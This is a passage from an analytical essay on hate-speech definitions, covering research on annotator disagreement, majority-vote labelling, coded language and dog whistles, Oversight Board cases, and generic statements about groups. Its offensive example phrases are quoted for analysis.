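| Offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 |

The annotator's own race mattered less. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

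The link between people's ratings and their attitudes to free speech is well supported, but it is a conjecture that people who value free speech, or who doubt that words do much harm, set a higher threshold. If they do, they dispute the second contested premise, whether the speech must be likely to cause harm. But someone with a higher threshold should be more lenient about everything. More conservative annotators rated the anti-Black posts as less toxic, yet they rated posts in African American English and posts with swear words as more toxic. A person can also consistently call a remark racist and defend the right to make it. Perhaps people who dislike restrictions avoid a word that invites them, or perhaps their ratings and their attitudes to free speech both follow from their politics. These correlations cover one attitude at a time, so they cannot distinguish between those two explanations.

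The strongest correlation in the table arises partly because the post and the questionnaire on racist beliefs express nearly the same opinion. The questionnaire treats denying that racial inequality exists as a racist belief, and a person who denies it will see little wrong with the post's request for a white history month. These annotators disagree about racial inequality in the United States at least as much as they disagree about hate speech.

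In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six rating each post. The results were in the same direction, although the link between free speech and ratings of racism fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The political pattern can also reverse. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that for posts about American elections, annotators further to the right were slightly more likely to choose "hate speech" (a correlation of about 0.14). This may be because more of those posts attacked people whom conservatives sympathise with. If so, the dispute is mainly about whom the rule protects, not the threshold for hate speech.

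### Country and moral values

For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) collected labels from 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five annotators from each country labelled each of 1,580 posts, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2 percent of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0 percent (Singapore and South Africa) to 83.7 percent (Australia and Britain).

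Much of this disagreement would occur without any cultural difference, because any two groups of five people will disagree fairly often. Lee and colleagues checked this by drawing random groups of five from the 25 annotators of each post, regardless of country. Two random groups agreed on about 81 percent of the posts, and two countries agreed on 78.8 percent on average. Nationality therefore added about two percentage points of disagreement on average and seven for Singapore and South Africa. Singapore's difference may come partly from recruitment, because only its annotators came from a platform called Tictag.

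Disagreement between countries raises the fifth premise, about whose reading counts. A company that applies one rule worldwide has to choose between British and Singaporean readings of the same joke when they differ. But the annotators have not taken sides on that premise, since a Singaporean who sees no hatred in a British joke has not said that British readers should defer to her.

In the largest study, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), 4,309 people in 21 countries rated how offensive they found comments in English and completed a questionnaire on their moral values. Differences between individuals explained 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, differences between countries 2.9 percent, and differences between larger regions 0.7 percent.

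Two moral values helped explain the regional differences: care, which means avoiding harm to others, and purity, which means avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation. People who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher on a five-step scale, compared with 0.05 points higher for purity. These effects are small, so most of the differences between annotators remain unexplained. The study also asked about offensiveness, which is broader than hate speech.

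### The group under attack

In a further analysis of the same ratings, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (*D3CODE*, 2024) found that raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people, and less about comments that the researchers had picked because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

The disagreement might be about symmetry, the premise that a rule should protect all groups alike. The most direct evidence comes from *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021). In that study, 857 American adults labeled 56 posts from the Gab Hate Corpus about eight groups, including women, Jews, immigrants and liberals. They also rated how intelligent and how friendly a typical member of each group was. Each extra point for intelligence, on an eight-point scale, went with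 3 percent more "hate" labels on posts about that group. If the trend holds along the whole scale, someone who gave a group the top rating would label about 23 percent more of those posts as hateful than someone who gave it the bottom rating. Ratings of warmth, which included friendliness, made no significant difference.

These participants probably weren't applying a principle. Matsuda gives reasons for protecting vulnerable groups more than others, but a man who thinks immigrants are stupid may just be less shocked by a post that says so. If asked whether the rule should protect immigrants and Christians equally, he might well say yes. The study supports the claim that labels depend on the target, but inferring a dispute about symmetry from that is conjecture.

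### Are some of the annotators simply wrong?

Carelessness is the most obvious rival explanation for disagreement between the people who label posts. In HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that led them to choose that label. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied posts that some workers labelled hateful and others offensive. For each pair of workers, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

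The workers had evidently looked at the posts, but a hurried worker would also highlight the slur, the most conspicuous word, and might then choose a label almost at random. Muhumuza and colleagues think the workers disagreed about where hatred begins, and stress that 405 of the 950 disputed posts in their test set split only between "hateful" and "offensive". In the other 545, at least one worker chose "normal", so more than half the disputes were about whether anything was wrong with the post at all.

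Unfamiliar vocabulary explains some disagreements better than differences in values do. One of Lee's posts contained a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Most annotators in Australia, Britain and South Africa marked it as hateful, but most in Singapore and the United States did not, probably because many of them didn't know the word. In the 21-country study, participants in North America and Western Europe reported not understanding about 6 percent of comments, compared with about 2 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. All the comments were in English, so some participants outside North America and Western Europe may have guessed rather than admit that they didn't understand.

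Missing context also contributes to disagreement. Lee and colleagues examined 400 posts on which annotators from different countries disagreed, and thought sarcasm was the most common single reason. "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" could be a friendly joke or a sneer, and the comment before it might show which. They thought personal bias on divisive subjects was the next most common reason. These were the researchers' guesses, since nobody asked the annotators, and the two researchers who made them agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56) before they discussed the cases.

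The instructions may also be unclear. Half the participants in the 21-country study saw a definition of extremely offensive language, and regions still differed in that half, though somewhat less. More thorough training can reduce disagreement much further. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes annotators in Myanmar who discussed their labels after each round of work. By the fourth round, average agreement had risen from 68.75 to 93 percent. Some annotators presumably learned the rule better, and others may have given way to more confident colleagues.

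### Telling a dispute from a mistake

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing what annotators see or what they have to say.

| What the researcher does | Likely result if it was a mistake | Likely result if values differ |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the reason | One person has misread the post or the rule | Both describe the post alike but judge it differently |
| Repeats the task weeks later | The labels change | The labels stay the same |
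| Shows the conversation, or explains a slur | The labels converge | The split remains |
| Swaps the target group and points out any change in the verdict | The annotator corrects it | The annotator defends it |

None of these tests is decisive alone. Having people label the same posts again catches slips, but people who have misunderstood the rule will repeat their errors. Repetition still takes little effort, and *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends it, though its authors knew of no earlier work on hate speech that had tried it. In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021), members of a five-person team gave similar posts similar labels 86 to 91 percent of the time on average. If that is typical, slips are common enough to explain some disagreements, but far from all.

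In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), annotators disagreed about hate speech even though they could read other posts by the same author. Their agreement on hate speech (an alpha of 0.52) was lower than on the author's stance (0.68) or sentiment (0.71). Reading the other posts can also mislead annotators into labelling a harmless post as hate speech because its author expressed bigotry elsewhere.

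Highlighted words explain little about an annotator's reasons, since two people can highlight the same word for different reasons. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) favours asking annotators directly why they disagree.

Linking a split in ratings to a group of people also takes more annotators per comment than most datasets have. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for comments whose ratings form two peaks. If the women's ratings cluster around one peak and the men's around the other, gender may explain the split. In two datasets with about five annotators per comment, some splits remained no matter how the researchers grouped the annotators. They estimate that 20 per comment would be enough. They conclude that race and gender consistently explain part of the division, but their results for Black annotators have different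 signs in different datasets. The sign also has opposite meanings in the paper's formula and its written explanation, so the direction of these effects is unclear.

### Can a model stand in for the annotators?

Hiring 20 people to label each post is expensive, so a developer might prefer to ask a language model to answer as a Singaporean or a conservative would. The evidence that this works is poor. GPT-4, now an old model, matched the American label on 80.6 percent of Lee's posts and the Singaporean label on 74.7 percent. When Lee and colleagues asked it whether a post was hateful "in Singapore", it matched the Singaporean label slightly less often, on 73.3 percent.

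Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that models playing assigned characters had biases that differed significantly from those of human annotators. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) shows that giving a model a personality type can change its verdicts. Such a change shows that the model responds to the description, but real people who fit that description might still disagree with the verdict.

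Another approach is to ask a model what percentage of annotators would call a post hateful. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) includes a prompt that does this for the Gab corpus. Under the prompt's definition, a post is hate speech if it contains profanity, even if the profanity is aimed at nobody. A model that followed this literally would count a post swearing at a broken printer as hate speech, so its forecast would depend on an oddity in the prompt's wording.

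### What a majority vote discards

Suppose five annotators label sentence B, "Arabs out of France". Two mark it as hateful because it tells French citizens that they do not belong. The other three read it as a crude demand for less immigration and mark it as not hateful. By majority vote, the sentence enters the training data as "not hateful", the same label as a sentence that all five marked as not hateful. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, points out that majority voting leaves the source of the disagreement unexamined.

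The loss grows when the vote is repeated. If 20 percent of a large pool of annotators share Leila's view of such slogans, and the company draws five people at random for each slogan, her side will win the vote on about 6 percent of the slogans, and their view will almost disappear from the data. If 40 percent share her view, her side will win about 32 percent of the votes, and their view will look like inconsistency because about a third of very similar slogans will carry the opposite label from the rest.

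Majority voting corrects scattered mistakes well. If Leila had clicked the wrong button, the others would have outvoted her. But it handles a stable minority view badly, because it discards that view as if it were a mistake.

### Keeping the split, choosing a jury or asking the public

The simplest alternative is to train on the spread of labels, so that sentence B is labeled 0.4 hateful. Muhumuza and colleagues compared this with training on majority labels, using HateXplain. Both classifiers were right on about 80 percent of the posts where annotators agreed and 58 percent of those where they disagreed. A third classifier, which predicted the labels of 106 annotators separately and then averaged the predictions, was right on 55 percent of the disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training cannot solve the problem, and that companies must change how they collect labels.

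That conclusion seems too strong. The test apparently counted the majority label as correct, so a classifier that had learned to predict the minority's label would have scored lower. The alternatives also reduced the classifier's average confidence in its mistakes. On posts split between "hateful" and "offensive", it fell from 0.71 with majority labels to 0.65 with the spread of labels and 0.50 with separate annotators. A platform could use low confidence as a signal to send disputed posts to a person.

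A score of 0.4 still doesn't show who the two dissenters were, or whether they had a reason. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that tries to separate spam and error from consistent differences between groups of annotators, which someone has to define first. The model would be less likely to treat Leila's label as spam or error if others in her group made the same choice on many similar posts.

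*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes that decision explicit. Its system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new post. The developer then allocates seats on a jury, for example two of five seats to Muslims. The software repeatedly fills the seats with randomly chosen annotators who fit the allocation, averages each jury's predicted ratings, and reports the median of those averages as the verdict.

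The annotators of an ordinary dataset also act as a jury, which Stanford HAI, a university research institute, calls "implicit" because the people who moderate content rarely chose its members. VentureBeat reports that when 18 moderators of online communities picked their own juries, they included almost three times as many non-white annotators as a large public dataset did. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity*, argue that raters who identify with the subjects of a comment give more nuanced ratings than randomly chosen raters, which is some reason to include the people under attack. But people still have to supply the original labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues warn that reading abuse of one's own group for a living is harmful. They ask for proper pay, free choice and mental-health support.

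Reserving jury seats for groups depends on the premise that, for example, a Muslim annotator can represent Muslims. The 21-country study found far more variation between individuals than between countries, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* found that members of a community often disagree about their own reclaimed slurs. The predicted jurors also never talk to each other, so they can't be persuaded. A developer can choose the jury that gives the verdict they want, although other people can see and criticise that choice.

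Public input goes further by letting people vote on the rules themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. For hate speech, this has a clear advantage over labelling posts, because organisers can ask voters about a premise directly, for example "Should the rule protect majorities too?" The weakness is that people readily agree on "Do not be hateful" but disagree about sentence B. If the organisers keep only rules with broad support, they will tend to drop the ones that would settle the contested premises.

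### Can a vote settle what is wrong?

All these methods count opinions, and a majority can be badly mistaken. White annotators in Mississippi in 1950 might well have labelled sentence C, the claim that a named group is inherently inferior, as fact.

Davani and colleagues, in their ethics statement for *D3CODE*, decline to treat any cultural group's labels as more "correct" than another's. That is a sensible warning against using their data to set policy, but it cannot hold for every label, because an annotator who doesn't recognize a slur will misread the post. The people a phrase targets can give evidence, often the best there is, of what it means to them and whether it frightens them. But a count of answers shows only what people think about whether a statement's truth excuses it, or whether dominant groups deserve protection, and a rule-writer needs their reasons. A vote also can't decide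 whose reading counts, because somebody has to decide first who may vote.

A company needs a rule while the argument goes on. A fair vote, like an election, can give the losers a reason to accept the result for now, but it doesn't show that the winners are right. The vote's fairness depends partly on what the company wants to learn. Some of Sap's participants scored high on racist beliefs and saw little racism in the anti-Black posts. A company has to count their views if it wants to know what the public will accept, but it has no reason to treat them as experts on whether a post is racist.

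## Can a definition based on meaning catch coded language?

Annotators can disagree about "Arabs out of France" because they can all see what it says. Test sentence D is a coded phrase with a harmless literal sense, like "inner city" in American politics. Many annotators would see only the literal sense and find nothing to disagree about.

Suppose a politician says that food stamps, American government aid for buying groceries, support many inner-city families. Her words literally mean that food stamps help families in crowded urban districts. She may want white voters to think of Black people, or she may just be describing where the families live. Either way, some listeners will infer that the programme mainly benefits poor Black people.

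*Code words in political discourse* (Khoo, 2017) describes a 2007 experiment that shows how far a speaker's intention and listeners' inferences can differ. Participants read a made-up news story about two congressmen debating welfare. Depending on the version, food stamps helped "inner city", "African American", "poor" or simply "American" families. The congressman who said "inner city" was a Democrat defending the programme. Among white participants, prejudice against Black people became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in that version, where the most racially resentful were less than half as supportive of extra spending as the least resentful.

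### Four kinds of dog whistle

In *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, Saul (2018) calls a dog whistle overt if its intended audience recognises the hidden message, and covert if it influences people who don't notice it. Either kind may be intentional or unintentional.

| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | In a 2003 speech, George W. Bush spoke of "wonder-working power", which fundamentalist Christians knew as a phrase about Christ | An imagined candidate copies a rival's remark about an old court case, unaware that it signals opposition to abortion |
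| Covert | A 1988 campaign advertisement showed a photograph of Willie Horton, a Black convict, without mentioning race | Television reporters replayed the advertisement in stories about crime |

Horton had raped a woman and stabbed a man while on temporary release from prison, and the advertisement blamed Michael Dukakis, the Democratic candidate for president. As people saw more of it, racially resentful voters became more likely to favour his opponent, although their level of resentment did not change. This link began to weaken after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist.

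Saul concludes that a covert dog whistle works through its effect on the audience, not by conveying a hidden statement. Like a deception, it fails once the audience recognises what the speaker is trying to do. *A Simple Theory of Overt and Covert Dogwhistles* (2023) accepts that overt and covert dog whistles differ but finds her explanation of the difference unsatisfactory.

The campaign is weak evidence because many other things happened in those weeks. But laboratory studies support the same conclusion, including the one on food stamps, where openly mentioning African Americans did not strengthen the link with prejudice. Saul's theory depends on voters not wanting to think of themselves as racist, but after the 2016 election she was less sure that they would reject a more obvious appeal.

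### Is the hidden meaning in the words?

Khoo thinks code words are not code for anything. If "inner city" had a second meaning, "Black", people should be able to use that meaning by itself. The phrase "a funny man who is not humorous" makes sense because "funny" can also mean strange, but "an inner-city pastor who lives and works in the suburbs" sounds like a contradiction.

Khoo concludes that "inner city" has only its ordinary meaning, and that hearers add the racial part because they already believe inner cities are full of poor Black people. The racial part is not a presupposition, because a speaker can deny it without contradiction. For example, a politician can say that food stamps help many inner-city families, most of them white. Someone who says "John stopped smoking", however, presupposes that John used to smoke and can't consistently add that he never did.

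If Khoo is right, the phrase itself contains nothing that a rule about content could forbid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from the philosopher Patrick O'Donnell that limits this conclusion. Terms like "welfare queen" seem to behave like Khoo's code words, but O'Donnell thinks they are connected with race directly rather than through an inference. That would give a rule-writer a better reason to list them.

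Some codes do have a second meaning. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes French online circles that use "Swedes" as a sarcastic name for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. In those circles, a remark about Swedes who have never been near Sweden would make sense, so the word passes the test that "inner city" fails. A content rule can cover this use if whoever applies the rule knows the code.

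The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready base their account on the speaker's persona, the kind of person the speaker's choice of words suggests. *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them* describes their 2019 work as adding social meaning to Khoo's account. Bush's phrase suggested to fundamentalists that he was one of them, and from that they could guess his other views. An accent can work similarly, but Saul points out that everyone can hear an accent.

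On the persona account, the hostile part of a dog whistle is what the words suggest about the speaker. A content rule could catch it only by treating a harmless sentence as hateful because of who else uses it. That rule would be unfair to people who picked up the phrase innocently, like Saul's unintentional speakers.

### What could a rule forbid?

A rule-writer who wants to cover sentence D can base the rule on content, intention or effects. A content rule based only on literal meaning allows "inner city", while one that bans the phrase also bans a city council's housing report that uses it.

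A rule based on intention would separate the council from the bigot, but a filter given only the phrase has no evidence of intention. An AI assistant sometimes does. If a user asks for a slogan that will sound harmless to most people but signal to racists that he is on their side, he has stated his intention, and the assistant can refuse even though the slogan alone would pass a filter.

The effect of coded language depends on who hears it. Saul describes a 2005 survey experiment that asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons or on programmes against poverty. When the question mentioned "violent inner city criminals", people with negative stereotypes of Black people became more likely to choose prisons, and people with more liberal racial attitudes became more likely to oppose prison spending. When the question left out "inner city", racial attitudes made no difference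 to the answers.

In another study that Saul discusses, an advertisement attacking wasteful government spending strengthened the link between racial resentment and people's choice of candidate, even when its pictures had nothing to do with race. The link disappeared when the pictures contradicted the stereotypes, for example by showing Black families while the narrator praised hard-working Americans. A strict effects rule would therefore restrict ordinary arguments about the budget, and whether it restricted a particular advertisement could depend on the pictures.

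None of the three conceptions of hate speech fits covert dog whistles well. On the dignity-based conception, a phrase that its targets don't notice doesn't weaken what Waldron called their assurance. Bigots may still learn from an overt code that they have company. The harm-based conception has a similar problem. The legal scholar Charles Lawrence compared racist insults to a slap in the face, and coded phrases seldom feel like that. If a dog whistle sways voters, people may lose benefits as a result, but that is very different from the injuries Lawrence had in mind.

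The incitement-based conception comes closest to catching coded language, because it depends only on how the audience responds. The encyclopedia suggests that coded speech may incite racial resentment, which is close to inciting hatred. But on Saul's account, the Horton advertisement made viewers' existing resentment count for more when they chose a candidate, without making them more resentful. That is not incitement to hatred as the Camden Principles or the German courts define it.

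### Knowing a term and judging a use

A classifier may have to recognise coded terms that somebody has already listed, tell their coded uses from their ordinary ones, and discover new coded terms. A classifier's success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it can do the others.

Early studies mostly tested recognition. For *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of about 300 dog whistles and asked a language model for their hidden meanings. The model did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle was. They also found that Perspective API easily missed hateful text that used dog whistles. *IYKYK* (2025), a paper on extremist slang, points out that they used only five samples to test whether the model could recognise dog whistles in real examples. Five is far too few to estimate the model's accuracy.

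Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) addressed the second task in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*. They used language models to separate coded from ordinary uses of known terms in sources such as Reddit and the Congressional Record, and collected 16,550 coded examples. The dataset is useful for studying how people use these terms, but less so for measuring how well models judge them. It includes only high-confidence examples, which are probably the easier ones. And because language models chose the examples, a similar model might score well just by making the same mistakes.

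Researchers had paid the least attention to discovering new coded terms. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) found only two earlier studies on detecting dog whistles in English, one by Mendelsohn and colleagues and one by Kruk and colleagues, and both had run only small tests of whether models could find new terms.

More recent papers give examples of models missing coded language, though these don't show how often models fail. *ToxiFrench* reports that GPT-4o-mini explained the comment "No more expensive than teachers and Swedes" as a literal comparison of prices. A human annotator who didn't know the code would probably have made the same mistake. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a newer one might know this code, but such slang keeps changing.

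Background knowledge can help. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compares two ways of supplying it for a post that said "trump" had sought visas for foreign workers. Software that looked up names in an encyclopedia returned a definition of a trump card, while a language model correctly explained that the post was about Donald Trump's businesses. A model can tell which "trump" is meant from the rest of the sentence, but the surrounding words may not reveal why someone said "inner city".

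A glossary also can't help when the hostility is implicit and no particular word expresses it, as can happen with a sarcastic compliment. The same paper reports that white grievance accounts for 24 percent of the labelled posts in Latent Hatred, a dataset of implicit hate, followed by incitement (20 percent), stereotyping (18 percent), claims of inferiority (14 percent) and irony (13 percent).

Even a good classifier will produce many false alarms if coded uses are rare. Suppose 10,000 posts contain a phrase and 200 of them use it as code. A classifier that correctly classifies 90 percent of each kind will flag 180 coded posts and 980 innocent ones, so about 84 percent of the flagged posts will be innocent. These figures are invented, but most phrases with an ordinary use will have a similar problem. Adding the phrase to a policy-conditioned classifier's rule does not specify which uses are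 coded.

### The rats of Knin

In 2021 a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited cartoon of the Pied Piper. The Oversight Board's June 2022 decision, *Knin cartoon*, describes the plot. Rats take over the city of Knin and want a "pure rat country", until a piper leads them into a tractor and they disappear forever. The video never mentions Serbs. But Croatian forces retook Knin from Serb control in 1995, some Serbs fled on tractors, and the piper comes from a village associated with a song celebrating the operation.

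Users reported the video 397 times. Croatian-speaking moderators decided about 40 times that it broke no rule, and nobody passed the case to Meta's specialists. Meta had told its moderators to apply the letter of its hate speech rule and not to assess intention. The company first decided that the video broke only the spirit of the rule, and later that it broke the letter too.

The Board agreed that the video broke the letter of the rule, which banned comparing people to inferior animals and did not require an attack to name its target. It recommended that Meta tell moderators the rule covers implicit references that people would reasonably understand. The comments and reports were good evidence that people understood the reference in this video. The Board did not expect the video to cause imminent harm, but thought a company could remove such a video anyway.

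A definition based on meaning works in this case if "meaning" includes what a reasonable viewer would understand. The Board inferred that the moderators had been looking for an explicit comparison. That is plausible, since Croatian speakers are unlikely to have missed every clue. If so, a clearer rule would have helped them. It would help less with "inner city", because a politician's speech may contain only the phrase, while the video contained several clues that supported one reading.

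### "From the River to the Sea"

Some phrases have no agreed meaning. "From the River to the Sea" refers to the land between the Jordan and the Mediterranean, which includes Israel and the Palestinian territories it occupies. Some people hear it as a call to destroy Israel and remove or kill its Jews, and others hear it as a call for Palestinian equality and self-determination. Hamas put the phrase in its 2017 charter, but Palestinians had used it long before Hamas existed.

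The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024) considered three Facebook posts from November 2023, shortly after the Hamas attack of 7 October and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza. One contained hashtags, one formed the phrase from slices of watermelon, and one was a community organisation's statement of support for Palestinians. The Board found that none of them attacked Jews or Israelis, called for violence or praised Hamas, and that Meta could leave them up.

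The members disagreed about the phrase by itself. The majority rejected a general ban, removal by default, and even using the phrase as a signal to send posts for review, because any of these would restrict too much political speech. A minority thought that after 7 October Meta should presume that the phrase glorified Hamas, and remove posts containing it unless they clearly showed otherwise. The minority based this presumption on Meta's rule on dangerous organisations, not its rule on hate speech.

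Both sides have heard both readings of "From the river to the sea", whereas a dog whistle has a reading that only insiders know. The Forward's *‘From the river to the sea’ is not hate speech* reports that the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation, told the Board that the phrase was hate speech because Hamas's charter contained it and because it made Jewish and Israeli users feel unsafe. The Council on American-Islamic Relations argued the opposite. The League's first reason is about who else uses the phrase, and its second is about harm. A person could accept that Jewish users were sincerely afraid and still think that most speakers meant something else.

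The minority's presumption would be easier to defend if the phrase, posted alone, usually expressed support for Hamas. Researchers working for the Board found no posts with the phrase that explicitly supported the October attack or called for the death of Jews, but their data excluded posts that Meta had already removed, so such posts may have existed. The choice between the two positions therefore depends partly on which mistake seems worse. The majority's approach leaves up some posts whose authors do support Hamas, and the minority's would remove posts whose authors don't support Hamas but didn't explain what they meant.

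### Suspicion and deniability

An honest speaker and a bigot can explain a coded phrase in the same way. In 2014 the Republican congressman Paul Ryan blamed a culture of not working "in our inner cities in particular". Barbara Lee, a Democratic colleague, called this a thinly veiled racial attack, and Ryan replied that he was talking about poverty, including rural poverty. Khoo thinks Ryan was clearly appealing to people who associate welfare dependency with Black Americans. That may be right, but Khoo's own theory implies the phrase alone cannot prove it.

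Sceptics complain that such accusations are too easy to make. Quillette's opinion piece *Whistling in the Dark* (2023) calls them a desperate attempt to keep the moral high ground, which is too sweeping, because the experiments show that some phrases do activate racial attitudes. But the experiments measured how audiences responded, so they cannot show that any particular speaker is racist.

Over-reading is also a risk when a filter is built from a word list. The lists of dog whistles in *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026) include "secure the border", "cartel", "foreigner" and "tiger mom". Such a list may be a sensible way to find posts worth reading, but banning its terms would block news reports about drug gangs, a daughter's affectionate joke about her strict mother, and posts that repeat a stereotype to reject it.

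Saul prefers to respond to a covert dog whistle by saying openly what it does. She expects the speaker and his supporters to deny it, but thinks the phrase will lose much of its influence anyway. She accepts that people can use dog whistles unintentionally, so a critic can say, without calling the speaker a racist, that a phrase will make some voters think about race. A journalist could have said this about Ryan's remark without deciding what he meant. Saul admits that this response doesn't change the audience's prejudices. It also works only where people are still embarrassed by them.

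## When does a generalization about a group become hate speech?

A dog whistle leaves its claim about a group unspoken. Many people state the claim openly, and a rule-writer then has to decide which claims to forbid. Test sentence E, the true statistic about a group's crime rate, can serve as the bottom rung of a ladder. The group and the figures here are invented:

1. "Last year the courts convicted 12 in every 1,000 Xs of a crime, and 6 in every 1,000 other residents."
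2. "Xs are criminals."
3. "Xs are criminal by nature."
4. "Xs are worth less than other people."
5. "Xs out of the country."

Rung 2 is a generic, a generalization without a quantity word. Rungs 4 and 5 are close to sentences C and B. Each claim goes beyond the one below it. In 988 of every 1,000 cases the courts convicted nobody, so the statistic hardly supports the generic. A crime record does not reveal anyone's nature, a bad nature would not determine a person's worth, and a low opinion of someone's worth is not a reason to expel him. Many people start at the top rung and look for a statistic afterwards.

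| Conception | Where it draws the line | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity-based | Rung 2 or 3 | Waldron's libel model covers linking a shared trait with something disgraceful. Bousquet also requires the defect to be inherent. |
| Harm-based, causal version | No fixed rung | Even accurate crime reports can hurt a group if people hear them constantly. |
| Harm-based, constitutive version | Rung 4 or 5, if the speaker has authority | The speaker ranks or excludes people by speaking. |
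| Incitement-based | Rung 5, or lower before a hostile audience | A call for exclusion urges discrimination, but a crowd may need only the statistic. |

Most of the difficulty is at rung 2, because people disagree about what a generic means.

### What does "Xs are criminals" mean?

A single X who isn't a criminal makes "All Xs are criminals" false. "Xs are criminals" is harder to refute because generic statements like this allow exceptions. "Mosquitos carry the West Nile virus" sounds true, although only about 1 percent of mosquitoes carry it, while "Canadians are right-handed" sounds wrong, although about 80 percent of Canadians are. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) discusses one explanation, that people sometimes read a generic as a comparison with other groups. The claim about Canadians would then sound wrong because they are no more right-handed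 than anybody else. On this reading, if Xs were convicted at twice the rate of other groups, "Xs are criminals" could sound true even if 98.8 percent of Xs had no conviction that year.

People tend to assume that a generic statement applies to much more of a group than they would require to accept it as true. *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications* (Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman, 2010) reports an experiment with sentences about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers". Some participants read the sentences and estimated how many lorches had purple feathers. Their average answer was about 95 percent. Others were told that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of lorches had purple feathers, and judged whether the same sentence was true. The percentages for which they answered "true" averaged about 70. This average isn't the minimum they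 required, since someone who answered "true" every time would have averaged 50. There was no such gap between the two groups' averages for sentences with "most".

Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, repeated the comparison with invented peoples as well as animals. In the first study to compare the two, with 213 American adults, the gap was about as large for people as for animals. This is surprising because participants in a separate study expected members of a human group to differ from one another more than animals of one kind do. Hearing a generic apparently outweighed that expectation.

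A speaker can therefore defend "Xs are criminals" by pointing to a small difference, while his listeners conclude that nearly all Xs are criminals. The experiments used groups that nobody had heard of, so the effect may be weaker for listeners who have Xs as neighbours and stronger for those who know of Xs only through such remarks.

### Generics and essences

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that generics help to explain prejudice. Children learn to use them before words like "most", which suggests to her that generics express the mind's default way of generalizing. On her account, people by default generalize quickly about danger, because someone who waits to find out how many mosquitoes carry a disease may be bitten by one that does. They assume that members of a kind share a nature, or essence, that disposes them all to the dangerous behaviour. When people think of a human group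 in this way, a few terrible acts by its members are enough to make them accept a generic like "Muslims are terrorists".

The claim about danger has mixed support. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* describes an experiment in which adults accepted 77 percent of generics like "Sharks attack people," although hardly any sharks do. But after three preregistered experiments, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) concluded in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* that earlier work may have overestimated the effect of danger. Cella and colleagues also describe a 2017 study in which people accepted threatening generics about human groups as readily as helpful ones. That study compared bad traits with good ones, so it could have missed a difference between bad traits and neutral ones.

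The claim about essences has better evidence. In 2012 Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek showed four-year-olds and adults a picture book about invented people called Zarpies, who varied in sex, age and race. Participants who heard generics, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", were more likely to treat Zarpie traits as inborn than those who heard "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Wodak and Leslie argue that a father who tells his children they can't count on Black people also teaches them that Black and white people are essentially different. Rhodes was more cautious about the cause and, according to PsyPost, thinks generics do not create essentialist thinking but signal to children which groups to apply it to.

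Later work suggests that the step from rung 2 to rung 3 is less automatic. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, used generics to teach 240 American children about a new group. The children always concluded that the group's traits were not accidental, but the four- and five-year-olds attributed them to upbringing. Older children chose upbringing or essence depending on whether the traits were cultural or biological. Someone who hears "Xs are criminals" could likewise attribute the criminality to Xs' upbringing rather than their essence.

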